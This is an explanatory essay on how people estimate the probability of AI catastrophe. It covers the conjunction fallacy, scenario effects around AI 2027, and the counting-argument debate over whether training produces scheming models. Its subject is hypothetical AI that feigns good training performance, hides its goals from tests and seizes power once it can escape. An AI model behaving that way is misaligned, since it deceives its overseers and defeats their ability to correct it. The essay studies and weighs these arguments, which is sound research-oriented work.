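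A critic who gives reasons avoids Alexander's fallacy but may still conclude too much. Francis Heylighen gives two main reasons for setting rogue AI aside in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. One is that living things have drives because they must keep themselves alive, while language models get their goals from users' prompts. The other is the frame problem: so many factors interact in the real world that no physical computer could work out the value of every possible outcome. He concludes that this "precludes" AI from converging on goals such as gaining power.

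The first reason does give grounds to doubt that an AI would spontaneously want to survive, but a user's prompt could give it a goal that survival helps achieve. The second shows that no AI can be a perfect maximizer. To rule out dangerous power-seeking, Heylighen must also assume that it requires nearly perfect maximizing. People are a counterexample, because they can't calculate the value of every outcome either, yet some have seized whole countries.

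Dismissing every danger because one scenario seems far-fetched is also a mistake. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a catastrophe caused by rogue AI and a 5% chance to one caused by human misuse of AI must give at least a 5% chance to some AI catastrophe.

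Thorstad is more careful, concluding that the leading arguments he examines "do not establish" Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that it is false. Anyone calling the risk negligible on the basis of his paper would also have to claim that no better argument exists and that the risk was very low to begin with.

### A test for readers

Readers can check any of these arguments by first identifying whether each claim is about what is possible, what is true in most cases, what is likely, or what would happen unless some condition holds. If the conclusion is about what is likely and the premises are not, readers can then look for the basis for the probability. It could be a track record, an experiment, an argument about how developers select an AI's goals, or someone's considered judgment, as long as that person presents it as a judgment.

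The argument "Intelligence and goals are orthogonal, so a superintelligence probably won't care about us" moves from possible to likely without giving a reason. Its premise is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, which doesn't show which combinations are likely. "Nobody can predict what AI will do, so extinction is too remote to worry about" has a similar gap, because human ignorance doesn't show that the probability is low. Someone who believes either argument should be able to give a rough probability for the outcome and say what evidence would change that estimate.

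## Do detailed scenarios make an outcome seem more likely than it is?

Detailed scenarios often make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In experiments, people tend to judge an outcome more likely after imagining it or reading about something that could cause it. But people also tend to underrate possibilities that nobody has described, so a detailed scenario sometimes moves an estimate in the right direction. Both effects matter for AI because people without a track record to base a probability on may rely on how convincing a scenario feels.

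### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In the other experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, though they didn't predict a better season record.

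Picturing a victory provides no evidence about how people will vote, so evidence can't explain the difference between the groups. Carroll attributes it to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. He also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined. This made no difference, which suggests that imagining the event was enough, even without an argument for it.

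In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter published similar experiments in which people imagined things happening to themselves, such as winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Afterward, the participants believed more strongly that these things could happen to them. Homeowners who had imagined having cable television were also more likely to subscribe later. About 47% did, compared with about 20% of those who had only received information about it.

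Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it. The effect seems to depend on how easily people can imagine an event, not on whether they are asked to.

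The evidence for these effects is suggestive, but much of it is old and comes from modest samples of students. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) describe more recent, consistent findings that people believe more strongly in an imagined future event when the images come easily and when the event fits what they know about their own lives. These findings are only correlational, and some events are easy to imagine because they are likely.

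If ease of imagining affects forecasts about AI, it will favor some dangers over others. After decades of films, most people can picture robots attacking soldiers. It is much harder to picture people gradually losing control by delegating thousands of dull decisions to software. Yudkowsky warned about this in a 2007 post on generalizing from fictional evidence. People who bring up *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI know it is fiction, but they may still start from it and ask how the real future will differ, as if the film were one observed case. The screenwriters chose its events to entertain, so it isn't evidence about what AI will do. Yudkowsky's point applies equally to films with friendly machines.

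### What an added detail costs

Adding a detail to a story can't make the story more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because A happens in every case in which A and B both happen. This is the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasters respect it. In April 1982, they asked 245 students about events that might happen in 1983. Half of the students judged an outcome alone, and the rest judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. That July, the psychologists put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The students answered the question about the flood, and the analysts answered the one about diplomatic relations.

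| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate, outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

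In every pair, the more detailed forecast got the higher estimate, although it must be less probable. In the pair about diplomatic relations, its estimate was more than three times as high.

The forecasters' estimates are partly defensible, because different people judged the two versions, and those who read about Poland may have learned of a danger that the others had overlooked. The two averages can't both be right, but either one could be wrong. If 0.47% was a good estimate for an invasion followed by a suspension, the estimate for a suspension from any cause should have been at least that high, and the detailed scenario revealed that it was too low.

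This defense doesn't work when the same person sees both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the share fell to 29%. The causal link between age and heart attacks apparently made the combination feel more probable.

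The best-known test of the conjunction rule describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. On average, one group estimated that about 10 would be bank tellers, while another estimated that about 19 would be bank tellers and feminists. The effect did not appear for James, a rebellious son of artists, where the average estimates were about 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans and artists. So the mistake is real but doesn't occur with every description. Because the replication used personality sketches, it doesn't directly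 confirm the results on forecasts.

Now consider a story about AI with five steps. A company automates most of its research, progress speeds up greatly, the resulting AI has a harmful goal, nobody notices in time, and the AI becomes too powerful to stop. Suppose that each step has a probability of 0.8, given the steps before it. The probability that the story is still on track after each step is then:

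0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33

A reader who finds every step quite likely may feel about 80% sure of the ending, but the whole story has a probability of only about 0.33. If the writer then adds that the AI wins by releasing a virus, and this detail has a probability of 0.5, the story's probability falls to 0.16. Yet readers who wondered how a computer program could defeat anybody may find the story more persuasive, because it now includes an explanation. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky recommends questioning each added detail. For example, if a futurist's story features China, he asks how the futurist knows that it will be China.

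However, 0.33 is the probability of that particular story, not of disaster. A disaster could also happen in other ways. If its probability is 0.1 in the cases where the story fails, the total is

0.33 + 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 0.40

Someone who multiplies the steps of one scenario and treats the result as the whole risk has therefore left out the other routes. (Multiplying premises, as Carlsmith does, avoids this only if the premises cover every route that matters.)

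The same habit can make people overconfident that AI will be safe. Tversky and Kahneman warn that when people think in scenarios, they overrate an outcome that requires a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, relative to an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If a plan for building safe AI needs five independent steps to go right, each with a probability of 0.9, it has a 41% chance of failing. No single failure looks likely, so the plan's success is easier to believe in than it should be.

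Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, which thought experiments can also do. But they considered scenarios "highly misleading" as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

### When a concrete story corrects neglect

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why a concrete story can also help. It proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people usually give the longer description a higher probability. Listing the members of a vague category, which is called unpacking, can remind people of possibilities they forgot or make them pay more attention to ones they remembered.

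Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital physicians at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they gave 50% on average. The others had three more diagnoses on their list. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, though together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. Physicians who saw the short list had apparently neglected diseases it didn't name.

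Naming just one possibility can produce the opposite error. The same researchers described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in the hospital, dying within a year of leaving it, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature. The physicians gave too much weight to the one outcome they were asked about because its alternatives were vague.

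A person who asks how likely a rogue AI is to take over, compared with "everything else", is in much the same position as the physicians in Tel Aviv. A person who asks only whether "something will go badly wrong with AI" may be more like those who saw the short list at Stanford, and may overlook routes to disaster that they would take seriously if somebody named them. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking the alternatives too and comparing possibilities that are about equally specific. For AI, this would mean writing equally detailed stories in which progress stalls, testers catch a harmful goal before release, or an AI with odd goals never gets the power to act on them.

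Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. Students in one experiment thought "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less probable than "death from a natural cause". In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples had no effect, while listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. Across six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that more detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They attribute this to the effort of processing a more complicated description.

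The amount of detail matters too. *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012) reports that people judge a product failure more likely after imagining reasons for it, but that the effect grows and then shrinks as they imagine more reasons. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), however, calls the original unpacking effect robust and reports that unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel.

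These mixed results suggest that a strange example could make a whole category of outcomes seem less likely. Even people who worry about AI disasters consider turning the earth into paperclips an atypical one, so someone who hears about it first may think AI disasters in general are less likely. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested the paperclip example.

To find out whether unpacking makes estimates more accurate, researchers need to know the right answers. *Bigger Not Better* (2014) reports four studies in which people predicted their spending and later reported what they had spent. Listing the expected expenses raised the predictions. This removed the error when people would otherwise have guessed too low, but it made predictions too high when they would have been about right. Facts can help prevent such overshooting. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a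 grip on real pandemic risks* reports that people perceived the risks of the pandemic more accurately after an exercise that combined imagined consequences with facts. Estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked against anything like a receipt or an infection rate. If a scenario raises someone's estimate, researchers can't tell from the rise alone whether the scenario corrected an underestimate or caused an overestimate.

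### AI 2027

The most widely discussed AI scenario of recent years is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over coding and then AI research. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing and a misaligned AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the authors.

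In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he and his coauthors knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. He accepts that more detail makes a scenario less likely, but thinks that working through one specific path can be useful even if that path is unlikely. This is a reasonable defense, because writing out a path forces people to decide what happens at each step, which can reveal gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. It also produces predictions that people can check. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post grading AI 2027's predictions for 2025, which nobody could do for the paperclip maximizer.

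But a story has to give one date for each event, while a forecast spreads its probability over many dates. The year in the title came from the authors' modal forecast, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and the remaining probability covers later years and the chance that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is only 48%, so the median is in 2030. A reader who remembers only "2027" will think the forecaster expects the milestone three years earlier than the median.

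Several newspapers made this kind of mistake when the authors released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025. *The Guardian*, for example, used the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in the coverage, which had compared the old most likely year with new median forecasts. In the earlier example, that comparison would show a three-year delay even if the forecaster had changed nothing. Lifland and colleagues admit that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

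The forecasts have since moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project shortened the timelines slightly again in a later update. These changes concern when AI will reach certain abilities. The likelihood of the deadly ending also depends on what goals such an AI would have and whether people could stop it.

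It is unclear how much the story itself changed its readers' estimates. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, which found that headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. But a headline is much shorter than *AI 2027*, and people can become more concerned about something without thinking it more probable.

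Readers can check their reactions to a scenario by writing down an estimate of the outcome's likelihood before they read it. If the scenario raises someone's credence in an AI catastrophe from 5% to 20%, they should be able to say what they learned that justifies the increase. It might be a route to catastrophe they had overlooked, or evidence that a step they had doubted is likely. If they can name only a memorable scene, they should go back to 5%.

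## If most possible goals are harmful, are harmful goals likely?

Even if most possible goals are harmful, a harmful goal isn't likely if the process that gives an AI its goal favors harmless ones strongly enough to make up for their rarity. Counting arguments get from "most" to "likely" by assuming that this process treats possible goals roughly alike. Part of their appeal is that they don't depend on any particular example. Someone who finds an AI that maximizes paperclips silly can substitute staples or sand without changing the argument.

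### Counting schemers

The most careful counting argument concerns scheming, which is when an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares this to a job candidate who claims to be thrilled about widgets. He considers advanced models that have goals, understand how developers are training them, and earn high reward, the score that determines how training adjusts a model. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

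1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want the coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with them.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because power would help with all of them and performing well in training is a way to get power.
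3. So, among the possible models that earn high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith's argument is better than the crude argument that developers will miss good goals because they are a small target. As Garfinkel's example of the steering wheel showed, people who can aim can hit a small target. Carlsmith's argument allows for some aiming because it counts only models that have earned high reward, but the worry is that schemers earn it too.

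The claim about schemers assumes that scheming helps a model achieve its goal. But training might keep changing the model's goal however well the model performs, or its chance of gaining power might be too small to make scheming worthwhile. Carlsmith takes both possibilities seriously, and if scheming rarely helps, far fewer goals lead to it.

He also separates two versions of the argument. In the "strict" version, the fact that there are more schemers directly implies that training will probably produce one. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version because he isn't sure how to make sense of that step, which seems to require that training is equally likely to produce each model. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 10/12, or 83%. But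 people usually choose a cuisine first, and if every cuisine is equally likely, the chance is 33%. If Bob loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

The missing step is easier to see in a formula. Let N_s be the number of schemers that earn high reward and N_n the number of non-schemers that do. Let w_s and w_n be the average chances that training produces an individual model of each kind. Then

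odds of a schemer = (N_s / N_n) × (w_s / w_n)

The count supplies only the first ratio. The strict argument sets the second to 1.

The second ratio can easily outweigh the first. Carlsmith uses a made-up figure of 2^100, or about 10^30, schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like. Training consists of many small adjustments, perhaps more than a million for a very large model. If each adjustment rules out half of the remaining schemer-like goals and none of the other goals, 100 adjustments make the odds of a schemer-like goal even, and ten more reduce them to about 1 in 1,000.

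But this works only if the adjustments rule out schemers faster than non-schemers. An adjustment that halves both groups leaves the odds unchanged, and the groups may not differ in reward, since schemers earn it on purpose. So training has to disfavor schemers in some other way. Carlsmith thinks it may do so because a schemer has to work out that pretending serves its goals and keep checking for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning might hurt its performance. On the other hand, training might produce a schemer's goal early and then fail to change it.

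Carlsmith is persuaded by the "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid them all. The number of ways is a reason to consider scheming, but it doesn't determine how probable scheming is. Carlsmith wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get raises, since hardly any goals lead to that. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" and admits that he may partly be deferring to the people around him, who take scheming seriously.

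In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, Carlsmith says that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of the counting argument. In 2023, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues its goals coherently, understands its situation, and is trained with basic methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He describes this as a gut estimate.

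One could reach a similar number by giving a credence of 0.2 to the view that training picks evenly among the models that earn high reward, in which case a schemer is nearly certain, and 0.8 to the view that it disfavors schemers and produces one only 5% of the time:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

Counting possible goals justifies the 1 in this sum but not the 0.2, which accounts for most of the answer.

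### "Some mind" and "this mind"

An older argument starts from the size of the space of possible minds. Arbital counts 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit minds, which gives 2^1,000,000 chances for *some* such mind to have a given property. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes a billion yes-or-no design choices, which raises the number to 2^1,000,000,000. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* used minds of up to a trillion bits.

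These numbers support "some mind" well, because even a very rare property will turn up somewhere in so large a space. Suppose that only one mind in 10^100,000 wants to count sand. Since 2^1,000,000 is about 10^301,030, about 10^201,030 minds would still want to. Yet a mind picked uniformly at random from the space would have only one chance in 10^100,000 of being one of them. A company doesn't pick the mind it builds this way, so that mind's chance of wanting to count sand could be higher or lower by any amount. Making the space bigger adds sand-counters but doesn't change either chance.

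Yudkowsky's stated moral fits this reading because it is about "all" and "some". He advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do. Arbital also uses the same numbers to make a hopeful point, that even if most minds have some property we dislike, we may still be able to find an unusual design without it.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges says he thinks people who worry about AI assume that developers draw from the possible goals at random. He quotes a passage that warns about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", meaning random goals. Nobody builds AI that way. The closest thing to a random draw would be an untrained neural network, which outputs noise. Gyges compares the argument to the creationist claim that evolution can't produce working proteins because almost all possible proteins don't work. That claim ignores that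 natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could produce one by modifying the other instead of starting from nothing.

The comparison is fair to anyone who predicts catastrophe only because so many possible goals are harmful, but it is less fair to Carlsmith. Natural selection favors traits that help organisms reproduce, and training reinforces behavior that earns reward. If scheming models earn as much reward as honest ones, the fact that training is a selection process doesn't show that it selects against scheming.

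### What is wrong with treating ignorance as equal probability?

When people don't know what a selection process favors, they may fall back on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to rank. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, though he warned that it could lead to contradictions. The idea is older. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined a probability as the number of favorable cases divided by the number of all "equally possible" cases.

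The principle seems right for dice and coins, but in those cases we also know something about the physics. The philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that manufacturers make dice as cubes and players roll them hard, so the physics is the same for every face. The principle requires only that we have "no reason to favor one over the other", even when we know nothing about the physics. Norton illustrates the result with Keynes's example of a book you haven't seen. You have no more reason to expect a red cover than a cover that isn't red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue a probability of 1/2 each. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

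Listing the most specific possibilities and treating only those as equally likely doesn't solve the problem when they form a continuous range, as the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889. His example starts with an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle of radius 1, so each side has length √3. Someone then draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, "at random". How likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides?

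One way to choose a random chord is by its ends. One end is fixed at a corner of the triangle, and the other is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. The triangle's corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite the fixed corner, so the probability is 1/3.

**A chord can be chosen by its distance from the center.** We pick any radius, choose a point uniformly at random along it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. A chord at distance *d* from the center has length 2√(1 − *d*²), which is more than √3 whenever *d* is less than 1/2, so the probability that the chord is longer than √3 is 1/2.

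**Choosing the midpoint.** Another way is to choose a point uniformly from the area inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is again longer than a side if its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the center. These midpoints fill a circle of radius 1/2, which has (1/2)² = 1/4 of the whole area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three calculations are correct, but each assumes an even spread of a different quantity. If the chords' distances from the center are spread evenly, their midpoints cluster near the center, because there is much less area there than near the edge. Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong because the question was badly posed. A proper version would have to say how someone draws the chord.

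Defenders of the principle reply that some versions of a problem are more natural than others. The physicist Edwin Jaynes required that we assign the same probabilities in two problems if we have the same knowledge in both, which sometimes leaves only one possible answer. Philosophers still disagree about whether this settles Bertrand's case. Nobody doubts the principle in easy cases, though. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, the sensible probability for each door is 1/3.

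A finite list of specific possibilities isn't always enough to determine probabilities, though. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If you count each particle's state separately, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them, so the probability that they share a state is 1/2. If you count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements (two and none, one and one, none and two), and the probability is 2/3. Photons, the particles of light, follow the second way of counting. Electrons follow a third, in which two can never share a state. Physicists could not have worked out which count applies to which particle just by thinking about it.

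### Dividing the same goals in two ways

AI goals raise the same difficulty. Suppose there are ten candidate goals. Eight are to make as many as possible of some object, such as paperclips, staples or drawing pins. The other two are to do what users want and to do what is best for them. Assume for the sake of argument that the first eight are harmful and the other two are not. If all ten are equally likely, the chance of a harmful goal is 80%.

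We can also divide the same ten goals into those where the AI wants as much as possible of some object and those where it wants something for people. If we have no reason to favor either kind, the chance of a harmful goal is 50%.

We could also split the harmless goals into more specific ones. Doing what users want, for example, could be split into serving nurses, serving teachers, serving farmers, and so on. If we split each of the two harmless goals into twenty, there are 40 harmless goals and still only 8 harmful ones, so the chance of harm falls to 17%. Serving nurses and serving teachers are versions of one goal, but so are maximizing paperclips and maximizing staples, and the 80% figure depended on counting those separately.

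None of these numbers is evidence about AI, but anyone who reports one has already decided, perhaps without noticing, which differences between goals matter to training.

Concluding from this that AI is safe would be the safe uncertainty fallacy. Some philosophers think that a completely ignorant person should use a range of probabilities, possibly from 0 to 1, or no probability at all. Either option seems more honest than a precise number, but is hard to act on.

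### The networks that should have failed

In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that the same reasoning has already failed in AI. They construct a parallel argument about overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A network needs a fairly specific pattern to do well on new examples, while one that overfits can give almost any answer to them. By this reasoning, more networks overfit than do well on new examples, so training should usually produce one that overfits.

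They apply this to a real experiment in which a network was trained on only 992 worked problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (including smaller numbers written with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network learned to add, even though about 10^430,096,561 of these assignments get all 992 problems right, and the share of those that would also be right on more than half of the new problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

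The argument also predicts that bigger networks should do worse on new examples, because they can express more wrong patterns. In practice, wider networks usually do better. Training succeeds even though bad networks exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others. In one case, ordinary training had found a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new examples, even though many of these bad networks were close to it.

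Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which they reject in general. Some philosophers would still apply it to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation, so Belrose and Pope also deny that goals are fundamental to an AI. On their view, training teaches a network many habits of behavior, and "goal" is a word people use to summarize them. If so, the network has no separate slot that training must fill with one of countless goals. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do seem to explain what people do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and see that the ticket will get them there. If an AI plans in the same way, it makes sense to ask which goal it is planning for.

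Belrose and Pope conclude that people should give scheming a very low probability, "perhaps 0.1% or less", unless somebody trains for it. Refuting the counting argument only returns people to whatever they believed before they heard it, so it can't support that number by itself. A probability that low requires evidence that training disfavors schemers, and the essay briefly offers some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behavior completely at a subtle sign that it can escape. That may be a good reason to doubt scheming, but it is about training and doesn't depend on whether the counting argument fails.

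### Was it reasonable to expect overfitting?

Carlsmith's main reply was that a high credence in overfitting would have been reasonable before the evidence came in. He returned to Bob, who now also has to choose how to spend his free time in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Guessing that Bob went to a film would be reasonable, even if he actually played golf. Learning that the guess was wrong would also give us little evidence about where he ate. Belrose and Pope themselves report that before deep learning took off, people commonly expected large networks to overfit.

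This defends the hazy argument well, but not the strict one. If training were equally likely to produce any function that fits the 992 problems, the chance of getting a network that can add would be practically zero. Even one such network is therefore overwhelming evidence that training doesn't work that way. Someone who only thought overfitting was fairly likely made a weaker prediction, so they have less reason to revise their view.

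It is also unclear how much evidence the success of ordinary training provides about schemers. A network that overfits gives wrong answers to new questions, but a schemer could keep giving right answers, for the same reason it did in training, until it had a real chance to seize power. Carlsmith asked Belrose and Pope to name the feature that training favors and schemers lack. If training favors simplicity, as many researchers suspect, schemers might be simple too.

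In another reply, a commenter on the essay argued that researchers' early attempts at training networks probably went wrong in many ways, including overfitting, before people found techniques that work. The later success doesn't show that nobody should have worried at the start. He added that nobody yet knows the techniques for preventing scheming, and that it matters whether people will get more than one try.

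In one experiment, an AI was trained on a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem. A commenter below the essay used this against counting arguments, because countless strange rules would also have fitted the altered training, yet the AI learned the intended one. But the researchers could fix the fault because they could see it, and a scheming AI would try to hide its goal from this kind of test.

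### Counting with weights

Other defenders say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. A network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and different settings of the parameters can produce the same behavior. For example, a network might have only two parameters, each either 0 or 1, and multiply its input by both. It repeats its input if both parameters are 1 and always outputs 0 with any of the other three settings. Counting behaviors gives each of the two a probability of 1/2, while counting settings gives 3/4 to always outputting 0 and 1/4 to repeating the input.

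In real networks, many more settings seem to produce a given simple behavior than a given complicated one. Counting settings could then predict that networks will learn to add, because "add the numbers" is far simpler than a list of 100 million unrelated answers. So the failure of counting behaviors doesn't show that every way of counting fails.

The weighted version can still point toward harm. Suppose that an AI's program is 1,000 bits long and that one harmless goal takes 20 of them to write down. The other 980 bits can be anything, which leaves 2^980 programs with that goal. Suppose also that there are 1,000 harmful goals. The odds of a harmful goal depend on how long those are:

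| Bits for the harmless goal | Bits for each harmful goal | Odds of a harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | about 1 to 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 40 | 30 | about 1,000,000 to 1 |

The number of harmful goals is the same in every row. Someone who believes the last row needs a reason to think that good goals take more bits than bad ones, and that real training weights goals by their length. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague on both points. He also doubts that schemers gain much from simpler goals, because both schemers and non-schemers must represent ideas such as honesty and reward to perform well. How simple something is also depends on the language used to describe it, as Cross and colleagues noted about their own theorem.

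A commenter below Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting possibilities adds once each one has been assigned a probability. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. A defender of counting replied that one can always count possibilities, as long as one weights each by its probability. That is true, but the argument then depends on whether those probabilities are right.

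Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, drew the strictest conclusion from this in March 2024. He had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay and agreed that nobody can infer what training will produce by counting behaviors. He thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of the space of parameter settings leads to scheming. Some evidence suggests that a behavior's volume in this space is a good guide to how often training finds it. But estimating the volume for scheming requires knowing both what a schemer does and how many ways a network could implement that behavior. Turner argues that anyone who could do this could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of why deep learning works.

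Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who has used counting arguments, accepted that arguments that count behaviors are invalid. According to Turner, Hubinger said his own arguments had always counted parameter settings or programs, but agreed that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to make the argument effectively. Turner therefore considers the question settled until somebody produces a better version, and says that counting provides about zero evidence for scheming.

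Turner says he hasn't shown that scheming is impossible, only that a common argument for expecting it fails. His conclusion covers models that learn from text and then get light correction from human feedback, not models that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own. He also calls two of his own papers, on why most goals favor seeking power, "irrelevant counting arguments".

His "about zero" seems right for the strict argument but a little too low for the hazy one. Someone who had never thought of scheming would learn from the hazy argument that many different goals could lead to it, so ruling out a few wouldn't remove the danger. That is useful to know, but it doesn't determine whether the probability of scheming is 25% or 0.1%.

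### Does every reasonable division favor harm?

In May 2026, a critic on the forum LessWrong compared counts of AI goals to maps. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on the common Mercator projection, which flattens the globe by stretching the areas near the poles. Counting goals likewise requires flattening complicated future minds into a simpler space, which can make the dangerous region look larger or smaller than it is. The critic thought counts should still carry some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train AI.

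A commenter objected that on almost any division of the possibilities, friendly goals take up a tiny share unless someone deliberately builds them in. The critic called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". The commenter was counting ways to divide the space and treating them as roughly equal, so anyone who distrusts counting goals has the same reason to distrust this count. Training on human language and human approval does build in a great deal of specific information about people, though it may not be enough, or not of the right kind.

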